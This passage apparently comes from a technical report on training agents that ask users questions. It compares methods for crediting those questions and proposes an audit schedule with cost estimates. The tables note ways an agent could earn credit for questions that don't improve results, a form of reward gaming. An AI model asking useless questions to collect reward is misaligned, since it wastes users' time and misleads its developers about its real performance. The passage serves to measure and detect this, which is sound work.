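| Answer-likelihood | About 10% to 32% more time | A known correct result or goal | Answers that don't point to the correct result | Credits information that doesn't improve results |
| Masked-answer | About 63% more time | Access to the model's probabilities | Answers that the agent ignores | Credits harmful changes and misses late effects |
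| No-question run | One rollout per run | A way to block questions | Tasks that the agent can do without asking | Can't judge individual questions |
| Paired rollouts | Up to one rollout per question, with one per branch | A restorable environment and a fixed hidden goal | Questions that don't improve results | Very noisy for any one question |

This schedule is an untested proposal based on these figures. It assumes that each step has 1,024 rollouts, as in Chen and colleagues' setup, and that a fifth of the turns are questions to the user.

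| When | What to run | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, all rollouts | Success rates, number of questions, asking rate by uncertainty, and any labels | Almost none |
| Every step, one rollout in ten | Masked-answer and answer-likelihood scores for questions to the user | About 2% more time |
| Every step, 16 random questions | One continuation without the question | Up to 1.6% more rollouts |
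| Every step, 8 random tasks | One no-question run | 0.8% more rollouts |
| Every 50 steps, 800 tasks | One run without questions and one with all the missing details filled in | About 3% more rollouts |

Together, these tests would add less than 8% to the cost of training, not counting the time to restore environments. After 50 steps, the random questions add up to an audit of 800 questions, and the no-question runs cover 400 tasks. Averages over those steps combine 50 slightly different versions of the agent, so they will be slow to show a sudden change. The scores in the second row can show one sooner, and the developer can then run a full audit immediately. Permission questions need their own tests with users who sometimes refuse.

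Smaller runs need a different plan. With 80 rollouts per step, as in CLEAT, the two random samples alone would add up to 30%, and 50 steps would be almost half the run. A developer could instead audit 200 questions near the beginning and 200 at the end, and accept a margin of error of 10 points.
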